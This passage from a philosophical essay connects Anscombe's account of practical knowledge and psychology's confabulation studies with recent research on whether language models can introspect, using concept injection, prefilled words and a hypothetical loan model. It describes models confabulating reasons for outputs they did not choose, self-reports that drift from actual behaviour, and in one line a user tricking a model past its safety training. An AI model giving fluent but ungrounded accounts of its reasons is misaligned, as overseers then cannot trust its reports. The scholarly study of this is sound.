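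Schwenkler's *Understanding 'Practical Knowledge'* illustrates this with a woman, Vashti, who is moving her hand. Asked why, she says that she is cracking an egg. Asked why again, she says that she is making a soufflé, and then that the soufflé is for her daughter's breakfast. Each answer gives the end to which the previous action is a means. Vashti need not have thought through these steps before she began. Her answers describe the order that makes her movements parts of a single action, and that order exists because she understands what she is doing in this way. Anscombe therefore followed Thomas Aquinas in calling practical knowledge "the cause of what it understands". Vashti's knowledge helps to bring about the fact she knows, whereas most knowledge depends on a fact that already exists.

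Anscombe used a shopping list to explain how a statement of intention differs from a record of what someone does. A man shops with a list from his wife while a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. If all goes well, the two lists will match. Suppose the wife's list says butter and the man buys margarine. He has made a mistake in his shopping, and it would be absurd for him to fix it by changing "butter" to "margarine" on the list. If the detective has written "butter", however, the mistake is in the record, and the detective should correct it. A statement of intention works like the wife's list. A loan officer who says "I'm refusing this one" and accidentally clicks "approve" has made a mistake in what he did, whereas an auditor who watched him and wrote down "refused" has made a mistake in the report.

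This kind of knowledge does not require introspection. Anscombe mocked the idea that it comes from a "seeing eye in the middle of the acting". If you ask the officer what he is going to do about the next application, he will look at the application. Once he has decided to refuse it, he can tell you that he is going to refuse it and why, without first searching his mind for an intention. If he searched his mind and found that he was in a refusing mood, he could only predict his own behaviour, as a colleague who knew him well could.

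Critics have found exceptions to Anscombe's claim. Davidson described a man who presses hard on his pen to make ten carbon copies at once. He may be making them intentionally without knowing whether the pressure is reaching the last sheet. Newstead (2009), in *Interpreting Anscombe's Intention §32ff*, defends the claim by appealing to the role that practical knowledge plays in action. Schwenkler gives up the strict version. God's knowledge, as Aquinas conceived it, needs no existing material, but people have to work with materials such as paper and eggs. They can therefore be mistaken about what they are doing or do something intentionally without knowing it, and they may need to look to find out how it is going. Schwenkler argues that their knowledge is still practical because they use it to guide what they do. Vashti may have to look into the bowl to know that she is making a soufflé, but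 she uses that knowledge to make it, while a guest who looks into the bowl does not.

Schwenkler's version seems right, but it leaves two gaps in explaining how people know their maxims. By deciding to refuse an application, the officer knows what he is doing and for what end. He does not know from the decision alone why the irregular income struck him as serious, or whether it would have seemed less serious if the applicant had lived on his own street.

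The other gap concerns standing policies. The shopping list determines what counts as a mistake only while the man is shopping by it. If he comes home with margarine once, he has made a mistake. If he does so every week for a year and never returns it, the list probably has little to do with what he buys, and the detective's record is better evidence of his policy on spreads. The same is true of Mandle's woman, who endorses helping others but never helps. Practical knowledge is therefore most reliable about a person's current action and its immediate purpose, and is much weaker evidence of the general maxims they act on over a lifetime.

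### What an artificial agent would need

People don't need inner observation to have practical knowledge, so an artificial agent would not need it to have something similar. It would need a statement of what it is doing that guides what it does. If its conduct did not match the statement, it would have to be disposed to correct the conduct, as the man with the list should exchange the margarine, and not just revise the statement. When asked why it was taking a step, it would have to answer from the plan that led it to take that step.

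A belief-desire-intention program goes some way towards this, because it can print the same plan that orders its steps. A language model that writes "first check the income, then the existing debts" and then does so also has a kind of shopping list, if the written plan guides the later steps. The loan officer's "Why?" is a harder case, because a reason the model produces only after the refusal can't have guided it. At best, that reason restates the purpose for which the model made the recommendation, as people often remember why they did something.

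Zhang and Varshney (2025), in *Conceptualizing Agency*, apply Anscombe's ideas mainly to people who use AI. They imagine a man sketching a robot, who knows without watching his hand that he is drawing and why. He then has an AI tool generate the robot's arm. When someone asks why he shaded the arm that way, he can only say that this is how the AI rendered it, so he has lost some of his practical knowledge. A full technical account of how the tool processed its data might not help him, because people who ask "why?" want to hear about goals, and such an account does not connect the shading with anything he was trying to do.

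People who work together also lose some practical knowledge. A sailor hauling a rope in a storm may not know the captain's plan, but he can defer to the captain, who does. Zhang and Varshney deny that anyone can defer to an AI system in this way. They hold that giving reasons requires conscious beings who recognise one another as conscious, and that an AI system's explanations only simulate giving reasons.

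The point about the sketcher is convincing, and it would apply to a loan officer who passed on a model's recommendations without understanding them. The argument about AI systems themselves is weaker, because Zhang and Varshney assert without argument that such systems lack consciousness. It is also unclear that practical knowledge depends on consciousness. Anscombe emphasised the order of means and ends and the role of the agent's knowledge in producing that order. Zhang and Varshney summarise her as holding that people act intentionally only if they know without observation what they are doing, which Schwenkler rejects as a strict requirement even for people. Researchers could at least test whether a system's stated plan controls its later steps without first deciding whether the system is conscious.

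### Experiments on people's explanations

Anscombe's account explains why people can usually say what they are doing and what for. It does not imply that they know everything that influenced them, and psychologists have found evidence that they don't. The classic paper is Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one of their studies, 52 passers-by in a shop said which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people preferred the one on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned the position when the researchers asked for reasons, and virtually everyone denied that it could have had an effect when asked directly.

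In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words and later answered questions that seemed unrelated. Some had learned pairs such as "ocean–moon", which might lead them to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. On average, such pairs raised the frequency of the expected answers from 10 to 20 per cent. The students seldom mentioned the words when they explained their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it.

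A third study, by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows, compared people's reports about themselves with the guesses of outsiders. 128 people read about a woman applying for a job at a crisis centre. The researchers varied several details, such as whether she was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee during her interview. The participants rated her and then said how much each detail had affected their ratings. Other people, who had not read the file, guessed how much such details would affect anyone's ratings. The two sets of answers were very similar, but except for the ratings of her intelligence, both had little relation to the details' actual effects.

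Nisbett and Wilson concluded that when people explain their judgements, they mostly apply common theories about what causes such judgements. If this is right, people have little *privileged access* to these causes, meaning a way of knowing them that an outside observer with the same evidence lacks. On this view, an explanation is correct when the common theory happens to be correct. But Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know more than observers do about what they are attending to, what they feel and what they plan. Anscombe's account is about plans, so the two views conflict less than they may seem to.

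Other psychologists questioned how much the experiments prove. Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller argued in *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes* (1978) that the participants often had no chance of answering correctly, because the effect of the coffee was a difference between two groups and each participant had seen only one version of the file. A student who said "Tide" because her mother used it may also have been telling the truth. Some students would have named Tide without the word pairs, and the word pairs may have reminded the others of their mother's detergent.

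Ben Newell and David Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious Influences on Decision Making*, offered a different explanation for the stocking choices. People may have looked at the pairs from left to right and switched to the next one whenever it seemed no worse than the last. They would then tend to choose a pair on the right without paying attention to position. A shopper who said she had chosen the pair with the better knit would be wrong about the stockings, which were identical, but she might be right that she had judged them by their knit.

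The stockings experiment does not show whether people would notice that they were defending a choice they had not made. To test this, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*, showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some of the choices, the experimenter handed participants the photograph they had chosen and asked them to explain why. Three times for each participant, he used a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead. Participants noticed the swap at the time in about 13 per cent of these trials, and even on the most generous count they detected no more than 26 per cent. The researchers called this effect *choice blindness*.

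Some participants justified their choice by features that only the wrong face had. One man said he liked earrings, although the woman he had chosen was not wearing any. This is *confabulation*, a sincere or fluent explanation that does not come from the real cause of the behaviour. Explanations after a swap were about as detailed, emotional and confident as those for real choices, so neither participants nor listeners could have told them apart by how they sounded.

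Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg later extended the method to moral opinions in *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012). They had 160 people fill in a questionnaire about moral principles or current moral issues, then used a glued slip of paper to reverse the meaning of two statements, so that people who had agreed with a statement now seemed to have agreed with its opposite. When participants went over their answers with the experimenter, 69 per cent accepted at least one of the reversed statements, and about half argued clearly for the opposite of what they had originally said. Researchers have since run a comparable experiment on language models, which sometimes disown text inserted into their responses.

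Choice blindness is partly a failure of attention and memory. People do not expect an experimenter to swap their photographs, and few have much reason to remember which of two strangers they preferred. The man's remark about earrings shows that he could have invented his other explanations, but it does not prove that he did. Claire Petitmengin and colleagues (2013), in *A Gap in Nisbett and Wilson's Findings?*, found that participants detected 80 per cent of the swaps when an interviewer first guided them through a careful recollection of how they had made their choice, compared with 33 per cent without the interview.

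There is also evidence that people can describe some of their decisions well. In a common method, people choose repeatedly between options that differ in several respects, such as flats with different rents, sizes and distances from work. Researchers then estimate from the choices how much weight each person gave to each feature, and compare the estimates with what the person says. Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein reviewed early studies of this kind in 1971 and concluded that people tend to overstate the importance of minor factors. However, Adam Morris and colleagues (2025) found in *Introspective Access to Value-Based Multi-Attribute Choice Processes* that people could often report fairly accurately how they had made such choices, including the weights they had given to the features.

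The two sets of findings are compatible. In the experiments on weights, people can see all the features and know that they are supposed to compare them, whereas Nisbett and Wilson chose influences that nobody would suspect. It is less clear how people come to report their weights accurately. Someone who decided at the start to care mainly about rent can report that decision, in the way Anscombe described. Someone else may remember that she kept choosing the cheap flats and infer that she cared mainly about rent, as an observer could. Both reports can be accurate, so accuracy alone doesn't show how a person arrived at hers.

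### Maxims and triggers

Some of these failures are compatible with knowing one's maxim. The position of the stockings is best described as a *trigger*, meaning something that affects what a person does without being part of the rule she acts on. The shopper's maxim was presumably to choose the pair that seemed best, to give the interviewer an honest opinion. The layout of the table affected which pair seemed best. She may have known her maxim and applied it badly, like the loan model that refuses low earners and misreads "2.400". The swapped photograph and the word pairs that made students think of Tide were also triggers. The photograph led people to give false explanations of a particular choice, but it gives no reason to doubt that they had tried to pick the more attractive face.

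The moral questionnaire bears more directly on maxims. People who argue for the reverse of a principle they endorsed a few minutes earlier can't have a firm grasp of the principles they profess. But the experiment tested only what they said, so it shows that their stated maxims were unstable, not which maxims they act on.

Kant worried about mistakes concerning the maxim itself. The shopkeeper who believes he is honest for honesty's sake, when he is protecting his reputation, is wrong about his purpose. The woman who leaves Ted to struggle misdescribes the circumstances in which she is willing to help. Both gain something from the mistake. Few of the laboratory studies test mistakes that benefit the person making them, because people lose nothing by admitting that they chose a pair of stockings for its position.

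A trigger can also become part of a maxim. Suppose the loan officer has a headache and refuses an applicant because of it. The headache is a trigger, and it would be odd to say that he acts on a rule about headaches. But suppose that for ten years he has been stricter with applicants from one part of town, and would be stricter with the next one too. His sensitivity to the address is then stable enough for the address to be one of the circumstances in his operative maxim. He may sincerely deny this, and he may be right that he never thought about the address. How regular an influence must be to count is partly a matter of judgement.

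It would therefore be unfair to demand that a machine list every influence on its decisions or prove that its deepest motive was pure, since no human officer could do either. But the officer can normally say which application he is refusing and what he means the refusal to achieve. If he has weighed income against existing debts in a hundred cases, he can often say roughly how much each counted. A bank can reasonably ask the same of a model. It should also check whether the address influenced the officer or the model, because neither the officer's sincerity nor the model's fluency is evidence that it didn't.

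## What counts as introspection in a machine

Suppose the loan model correctly reports to the bank that the applicant's address affects its recommendations. It may be repeating an article about biased lending software from its training data. It may have inferred this from its last fifty recommendations, as an auditor would. Or its answer may depend on the same activations that contributed to its recommendation to refuse the loan. Nobody would call repeating an article introspection, but researchers disagree about what more introspection requires. This is partly why Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *Introspective Machines*, can argue that language models may be better at introspection than people, while Zakharova (2025), in *Missing the Subject*, doubts that current models introspect at all.

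### The lightweight definition

*Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comșa and Shanahan, 2025) proposes the most permissive of the main definitions, a "lightweight" one. A model's report about itself is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links that state or mechanism to the report. The definition leaves out consciousness and does not require the model to observe its own states directly.

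Even this definition excludes many self-reports. Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process. It listed six steps, from brainstorming to revision, and claimed to have read the poem aloud several times, which it could not do. A charitable reader could match some of the other steps to real processes, since the rhymes in the first lines, for example, did influence the later ones. But by far the most likely explanation is that the model was imitating how human writers describe their work, so its report lacks the causal link the definition requires.

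Their positive example is about *temperature*, a setting that controls how randomly the program picks each token. If the last layer gives token i the score zᵢ, the token's probability at temperature T is

P(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Take a model that gives "refuse" 70 per cent and "approve" 30 per cent at a temperature of 1. At 0.5, "refuse" rises to about 84 per cent, and at 2 it falls to about 60. Whoever runs the model chooses the temperature, and nothing in the prompt reveals it.

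When Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini 1.0 Pro to estimate its temperature, it usually denied having one, and sometimes took the question to be about body heat. They then asked it to write a short sentence about elephants and to judge from the sentence whether its temperature was high or low. At 0.5 it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth, and answered "low". At 1.5 it wrote "Relentless hordes stampeded across flood plains for love hidden in quivering scents", and answered "high". A correct answer reached this way meets the lightweight definition, because the temperature shaped the sentence and the model inferred its answer from the sentence. Comșa and Shanahan did not measure how often the answers were correct, because they only wanted a clear example of the concept.

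Many people will feel that this isn't introspection. Zakharova imagines a person who writes a paragraph about elephants, rereads it, finds it muddled and concludes that she must have been anxious when she wrote it. She may be right, and the anxiety may have caused the muddle, but she could have judged a stranger's paragraph the same way. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) gives a simpler case. An experimenter takes a sleeping woman's temperature and shows her the thermometer when she wakes. She correctly reports a fever, and the fever caused the reading that caused her report. As the forum post *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* points out, the lightweight definition is plausible only once it specifies which causal processes count.

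However, some psychologists think that people know much of their own minds by applying to themselves the theories they use to understand others, and Comșa and Shanahan deliberately follow this view in their lightweight definition. If the view is right, the woman who rereads her paragraph is doing openly what people usually do without noticing.

### Privileged access

Song and colleagues want a definition of introspection that explains why anybody would ask a model about itself. If an outside evaluator could reach the same answer by the same method, one might as well use the evaluator. They therefore define introspection as a process that gives a system information about its internal states more reliably than any process that a third party without special knowledge could use with the same amount of computation or less. The process can still make mistakes.

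The researchers tested the temperature example in two studies. Gemini 1.0 and 1.5 were no longer available, so they used GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the first study, each model wrote a sentence and then judged whether its own temperature was high or low, while the researchers varied the real setting from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1. The instructions called for a sentence that was factual, "crazy" or neither, about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from the game *World of Warcraft*). Whatever the real setting, every model nearly always reported a high temperature after writing a crazy sentence and a low one after writing a factual sentence. Three of the four also answered "high" more often for the imaginary animals than for elephants.

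The second study compared a model's judgement of itself with its judgement of other models. The researchers took the sentences written at temperatures of at most 0.5 or at least 1.5 and showed them, with their prompts, to all four models. Models judged the temperature of their own sentences no more accurately than other models did, and no model did better than chance.

These results weaken the example more than the lightweight definition, which requires accuracy and so already excluded wrong answers. They show that a few correct answers prove little, but not that privileged access to temperature is impossible. A model's activations contain information about how probable each token was before the program drew it, and a run of improbable tokens would suggest a high temperature. An outsider who saw only the text would lack this information, though the four models apparently didn't use it.

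Whether a model's access is privileged depends on what an outside observer is allowed to do. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as having strict privileged access to something if its internal states encode it and an observer who knows only the model's input and output texts can't reliably recover it. An auditor who saw one refusal could not tell that the address had mattered. If she could submit the same application a thousand times with different addresses, she could find out without looking inside the model. Under Song and colleagues' definition, the thousand trials are a fair comparison only if they take no more computation than the model's answer, and they would normally take more. A model that could reliably report at once whether the address had mattered would have a useful advantage over the auditor.

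Zakharova thinks that even reliable access would not be enough for introspection. Following the philosopher Sydney Shoemaker, she argues that a person who feels hungry can't sensibly wonder whether the hunger is someone else's. A model that judges its temperature from a text can be wrong about whose temperature it is judging, since another system may have written the text. This describes well what is odd about the temperature case, but it applies mainly to reports that rely on public evidence. Zakharova also argues that current models lack a lasting subject to do the introspecting, because only a record of the conversation connects one step with the next. That matters if the question is whether anyone is there to introspect, but less to a bank that wants to know whether a statement about the address is true.

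### Lindsey's four criteria

Jack Lindsey, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, tried to specify the causal link. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey 2025), he counts a model's description of its internal state as introspective only if it meets four criteria.

1. *Accuracy.* The description must be true. A model that claims to know something it does not know fails here.
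2. *Grounding.* The description must depend causally on the state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different description. A model may correctly call itself "a transformer-based language model" (the transformer is the usual design for such models) only because its developers trained it to say so.
3. *Internality.* The influence must not pass through the model's own output. Suppose a user has tricked a model into ignoring its safety training, and the model works this out by noticing how strange its earlier answers were. Its conclusion is accurate and grounded, but anyone who read the conversation could have reached it.
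4. *Metacognitive representation.* The model must register the fact about its own state before or while reporting it. Suppose researchers stimulate a model so that it tends to say "love", and then ask what it is thinking about. It begins with "I am thinking about", as anyone might, and the stimulation supplies the next word. The resulting sentence is true, but the model had not recognised anything about itself until it finished the sentence.

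The temperature example fails the third criterion but meets a rival definition by Felix Binder and colleagues, under which introspection is access to facts about oneself that nobody could derive from the training data alone. The temperature is such a fact because it can change with every conversation. Lindsey's 2026 version of the paper rejects this definition as too weak because it counts the example as introspection.

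It is hard to establish that a model's report is grounded in the internal state it describes. Researchers usually change the state and check whether the report changes too, but the intervention may change the report in a way that doesn't involve the state. Adam Morris and Dillon Plunkett (2025) call this "causal bypassing" in *Tests of LLM Introspection Need to Rule Out Causal Bypassing*. For example, fine-tuning a model to take risks may also teach it to say "I am risk-seeking". It would then keep saying so even if its preference for risk were removed. Comparing the model before and after fine-tuning would wrongly suggest that the report depended on the preference, when both depended on the training.

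Internality, the requirement that a model introspect without using its own output, is more controversial. A commenter on *Introspection in LLMs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that a model can do only a limited amount of thinking before it has to produce a token, so the requirement would exclude many legitimate kinds of introspection. The commenter sees the difficulty of telling direct knowledge from inference as a weakness of the measurements that should not be part of the definition. The objection seems right for models that reason in writing. If a model writes down its reason, acts on it and later rereads it, its report relies on its output, but the reason it reads may be the one it acted on.

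Lindsey admits he has only indirect evidence for the fourth criterion. In a method called concept injection, he adds the activation pattern of a known concept to a model's activations, then asks the model whether it notices an unexpected thought. If the concept is "love", a tendency to say that word would not by itself make the model answer "yes", so he infers that the model must have registered something about the tendency.

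### A rule that only passes for self-knowledge

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, think this inference is premature. (This is Shashwat Singh, not the Singh who wrote *Automated Kantian Ethics*.) They set two conditions for introspection in a strong sense. The first is privileged access, which requires the report to depend on internal states beyond anything the input reveals. The second is *second-order computation*, which requires something in the model to represent one of the model's own representations, with a content such as "my answer was a guess", and this higher-order representation to produce the report.

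A model computes something from its activations whenever it produces a word, so doing this is not enough to count as introspection. A model that labels a film review "positive" derives the label from its internal states, but nobody takes this as introspection about those states. Singh and colleagues compare introspection to what a "reflective" computer program does. An ordinary program uses the values in its memory, while a reflective program can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on the descriptions.

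Their main example is a very simple rule. Let h be the list of activations at some point in the model and ‖h‖ its norm, which is its length as a vector:

‖h‖ = √(h₁² + h₂² + … + hₙ²)

A simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever ‖h‖, the norm of a model's activation vector, exceeds a fixed threshold. Injecting a concept adds another vector to h and may well push the norm over the threshold, so the rule could detect injections very reliably. Its reports would be accurate and would depend on the internal state without passing through any earlier output. Yet the rule no more monitors its own thoughts than the bimetallic strip in a thermostat thinks about the temperature. The strip bends when it gets warm, and saying that it "represents" the temperature adds nothing to that explanation.

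Singh and colleagues hold that accuracy alone can never show whether a model meets the second-order condition. A simple detector that triggers the right sentence and a genuine self-monitor could give the same answer on every trial, so more correct answers can't show which one a model has. Researchers need situations in which the two would behave differently, and eventually evidence about how the model works inside.

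The definitions give different results for the cases so far, assuming that each report is correct:

| | Comșa and Shanahan | Song and colleagues | Lindsey | Singh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging temperature from one's own sentence | Yes | No | No | No |
| "I am thinking about love" | Yes | Yes, if outsiders see only text | No | No |
| The threshold rule | Yes | Yes, if outsiders see only text | Unclear | No |

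Lindsey's position on the threshold rule is unclear. The rule passes his first three criteria and would answer his yes-or-no question correctly, but whether it has a metacognitive representation depends on what counts as one, and he deliberately leaves the mechanism open in his definition.

A defender of the functional definitions can say that the threshold rule doesn't refute them. Singh and colleagues concede that the researchers they criticise define introspection by what it does, and that they themselves object to the stronger reading suggested by phrases like "introspective awareness". The defender can add that the same doubt would apply to people's reports about themselves, since counting how often "I feel uneasy" is true doesn't rule out a simple detector behind the report. Some researchers do claim evidence about the inner workings. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*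 (2026) adopts Lindsey's criteria and defends a "functional metacognitive interpretation", on which a model processes information about its internal state and regulates whether to express it before answering.

Singh and colleagues suggest three signs of second-order computation but no decisive test, partly because philosophers disagree about what makes anything a representation. First, a detector of abnormal processing should respond to different kinds of abnormality. Second, the model should use the detector's signal for other purposes, such as hedging its answers. Third, the signal should follow the state it supposedly represents when researchers separate that state from its usual cue, for instance by injecting a concept without raising the norm. All three signs concern what the detector does, so the two sides are closer than they sound. Much of their disagreement is about how rich the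 function has to be before it counts as introspection.

### Three models of self-knowledge

Philosophers have had a version of this argument about people for centuries, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) describes the main positions. One is that people have an *inner sense*. John Locke thought the mind perceives its own operations much as the senses perceive objects, and David Armstrong described introspection as a "self-scanning process in the brain". Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich proposed a mechanism that could almost be a computer program. If you want your father to fly to Hong Kong on Sunday, the mechanism copies the content of that desire, puts "I desire that" in front and stores the result among your beliefs.

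Singh and colleagues criticize claims that models have something like an inner sense, and Lindsey's fourth criterion also concerns such a sense. But Nichols and Stich's mechanism is a reason not to set the standard for introspection too high. It merely copies a state and adds a prefix, which is not very different from completing "I am thinking about" with "love". It does more than that only because it produces a new belief, which the person can use in further reasoning.

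A second model is *inference* from one's own behaviour and circumstances. I might notice that I keep driving across town for Thai food and conclude that I like it. Nisbett and Wilson's experiments are the standard evidence for this view. Alison Gopnik added evidence from children, who learn to attribute false beliefs to their own past selves no earlier than to other people. The temperature example fits, and so would a loan model that analysed its last fifty recommendations. However, hardly anyone thinks inference accounts for all self-knowledge, and Nisbett and Wilson didn't either.

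On the third model, people often answer questions about their minds by looking at the world. If someone asks whether you believe that Stanford is south of Berkeley, you think about California rather than about yourself. The loan officer does something similar when he looks at the next application to say what he will do about it. Philosophers call these "transparency" accounts, and they disagree about whether the process is introspection, because it doesn't detect a state that was already there.

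A language model could easily answer questions about its own decisions by examining the case at hand. Asked whether it would refuse an applicant, it can assess the application and report the result. If fine-tuning made it stricter, its report would probably become stricter as well, without any mechanism for inspecting its own states. This method works for reporting the decision, but much less well for reporting the reason. When the model reassesses the application to identify what counts against it, it will pick out irregular income, because people generally regard that as a reason. It won't pick out the applicant's address, even if the address changed the decision. The method therefore tends to produce the maxim the model would endorse, and doesn't reveal where the model's conduct departs from it.

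### Which definition matters for maxims

Knowing a maxim may not count as introspection on any of the traditional accounts. Most philosophers restrict introspection to what is going on in the mind now or was a moment ago, and few believe that people can directly introspect their character traits. A maxim is more like a trait, because it covers what the agent would do in circumstances that have not come up. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) offers a definition that fits maxims better, describing introspection as hidden reasoning over the model's own policy, which is its pattern of responses to different inputs. Lindsey would rather call this self-modelling and reserve "introspection" for access to internal states, but the choice of term does not affect whether an agent can know its maxims.

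The universal law test takes a stated maxim as its input. For a single run, that statement only has to be true. The result would be the same whether the statement came from an inner sense, the model's inspection of its own record, an auditor, or a threshold rule that always printed the right maxim.

An agent that keeps applying the test to itself needs more than an accurate description of its maxims, because they can change. Suppose the lender's model learned in training to describe itself as refusing applicants with irregular incomes, and the description is correct. The lender then fine-tunes it on new decisions, and it begins to rely on applicants' addresses. If the description does not depend on what the model does, the model will keep outputting the old maxim, which will keep passing the test. Morris and Plunkett give the same reason for caring about grounding, which is that stored self-knowledge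 can't cover every new situation, whereas a report that depends on the process it describes is more likely to stay true.

*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) sets the same two conditions for introspection, accuracy and causal dependence. It points out that a model can meet the first without the second if it describes itself accurately through a mechanism unconnected with what it describes, and it calls such a model a "correct confabulator". The model would pass any test that only compared its statements with its behaviour, but its self-descriptions could become inaccurate without warning after the next update.

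An agent can test the right maxim without meeting either of the stricter conditions, privileged access and second-order representation, but they matter for other purposes. Privileged access makes it worth asking the model instead of auditing it, and it would be especially useful to an agent that has to test its maxim before acting and can't run a thousand trials first. Second-order representation may matter to Kantians who think a moral agent must be able to consider a maxim as its own and give it up.

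Both necessary conditions must hold for every part of the maxim, and the purpose is the hardest part to check. A bank could train its model to give more weight to irregular income and find that the model's account of the circumstances changes accordingly. The model's stated purpose, to protect the lender from default, might still only repeat what people usually say. To check it, the bank could train one copy of the model to refuse loans that would lose the lender money and another to refuse loans that would ruin the borrower. Both copies would refuse many of the same applicants. If each copy could report whose losses it was trying to prevent, and its report changed when further training changed its purpose, the bank would have some reason to believe what it said about its purpose.

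## Whether models can detect and name their own internal states

The bank could check what its two copies said about their purposes only because it had trained those purposes into them. Any test of a model's reports about itself likewise requires someone to know the right answer. In concept injection, researchers add a concept of their choosing to a model's activations, so they know what an accurate report would say. Much of the recent dispute about introspection in language models concerns the results of this method.

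### Injecting a concept

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey starts by finding the activation pattern of a concept, such as bread. He gives the model the request "Tell me about bread" and records its activations at one layer, on the last token before the reply. These numbers reflect many things besides bread, including the fact that a user is asking for information. Lindsey therefore records the activations for the same request about many other words and subtracts their average:

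v = h(bread) − average of h(other words)

Most of what the requests have in common cancels out, and the remaining vector v stands for bread. To inject the concept, he adds v to the activations at the same layer while the model is processing an unrelated text:

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength of the injection. The text of the prompt does not change, so nobody could tell from reading it whether an injection was taking place.

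Lindsey tells the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into it and will do so in half of the trials, then asks whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. The injection begins just before this question and continues throughout the reply. Lindsey counts a trial as a success only if the model replies coherently, affirms that there is an injected thought and names the right concept. The model must also affirm the injection before mentioning the concept, so that it cannot infer the injection from its own words.

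Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, two Anthropic models from 2025, did best. They succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials when Lindsey injected at the most effective strength into a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. They produced no false positives in 100 trials without an injection.

Models usually failed to report a weak injection. A very strong one took over the reply, so that a model injected with "dust" described a speck of dust as if it could see one. In some trials, the model denied detecting a concept that still affected its reply. After an injection of "ocean", one model replied, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

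Lindsey injected the same concepts while asking Opus 4.1 unrelated questions whose answer was "no", and it did not say "yes" any more often, which suggests that injections do not just make the model more likely to answer "yes". An injection might instead make the model more likely to talk about the injected concept, such as bread, and claiming to detect a thought about bread would be the easiest way to do so. To test this, Lindsey told the model that it could talk about any concept if it detected nothing, and it still succeeded in 18 per cent of 50 trials.

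Explaining the experiment to the model seems to matter a great deal. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", 2 of 50 replies suggested that the model had recognised the injected concept. He also warns that researchers can check only whether the model detected the concept and named it correctly. Opus 4.1 may have made up its description of one injected thought as "overly intense".

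### Words the model did not choose

Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to the subject of maxims because it concerns what a model intended. Lindsey gives the model a sentence, asks which word comes to mind, and writes a random answer, such as "bread", into the model's reply, a technique called *prefilling*. Lindsey then asks whether the model meant to say that or whether it was an accident. The model usually answers, correctly, that it was an accident.

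He then repeats the conversation, but injects the concept of bread while the model is processing the original sentence, before the prefilled answer. The model is then more likely to claim that it meant to say "bread". Injecting the concept of another word has less effect, and so does injecting bread later, while the model is processing the question of whether it meant its answer. The model can still copy out the original sentence, so the injection has not simply overwritten what it read.

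The injection changes the model's answer about its intentions even though the text is the same both times, so the answer must depend partly on activations from before the word appeared. An explanation given after a decision can therefore draw on the model's internal state before the decision.

But the model did not choose the word in either version, so it is wrong when it accepts "bread" as intended. Its answer seems to depend on whether a matching concept was active beforehand, not on whether that concept produced the word. Davidson's climber also thought of letting go just before he let go, but he did not act on that thought. After accepting the word, the model invented a reason why bread had come to mind. In one case, it then withdrew the explanation as too strange. This closely resembles choice blindness in people, except that Lindsey also planted the thought that made the swap convincing.

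A loan model could make the same mistake. If the concept of default was active while it was processing an application, it might later report that it had recommended refusal to prevent default, even if the applicant's address had determined its recommendation.

Later work gives some idea of what the model compares the word with. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured the *entropy* of models' predictions, which is low when one next token is much more likely than the rest and high when many are about equally likely:

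H = −Σ p log p

where the sum runs over the vocabulary and p is each token's probability. Given an open-ended request, a model trained as an assistant has largely settled on a topic before it produces its first token. If the researchers prefill the start of a reply on a different topic, entropy rises. Each of five models also had lower entropy when continuing its own text than when continuing another model's. Models can report prefills in words as well, but G. and Lindsey find that these reports rely on a separate mechanism, which comes into play only just before the model gives its verdict.

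So a model can have something like a plan before it writes, and its behaviour can respond to a departure from that plan even when it doesn't report one. Models' reports may also rely on superficial cues. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang and Mahajan (2026) prefilled models' responses with answers that went against the models' preferences. When asked, Claude Opus 4.5 flagged 9 to 35 per cent of these answers as foreign, with no false positives. Models flagged answers mainly because of a mismatch in style, while a mismatch with their preferences mainly affected whether they returned to their usual answer. A model might therefore mistake a reason that someone else inserted in its style for its own.

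### Detection without content

Lindsey's control for a general tendency to say "yes" does not give the same result in every model. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller open-weight model. They compared the scores that its last layer gave to "yes" and "no", allowing for its usual preference for "no". By this measure, the model detected injections with up to 97 per cent accuracy, but this apparent detection was entirely a general shift towards "yes". The same injections raised the score for "yes" by almost exactly as much when the question was whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment, and the two effects had a correlation of 0.999 across 40 combinations of layer and strength.

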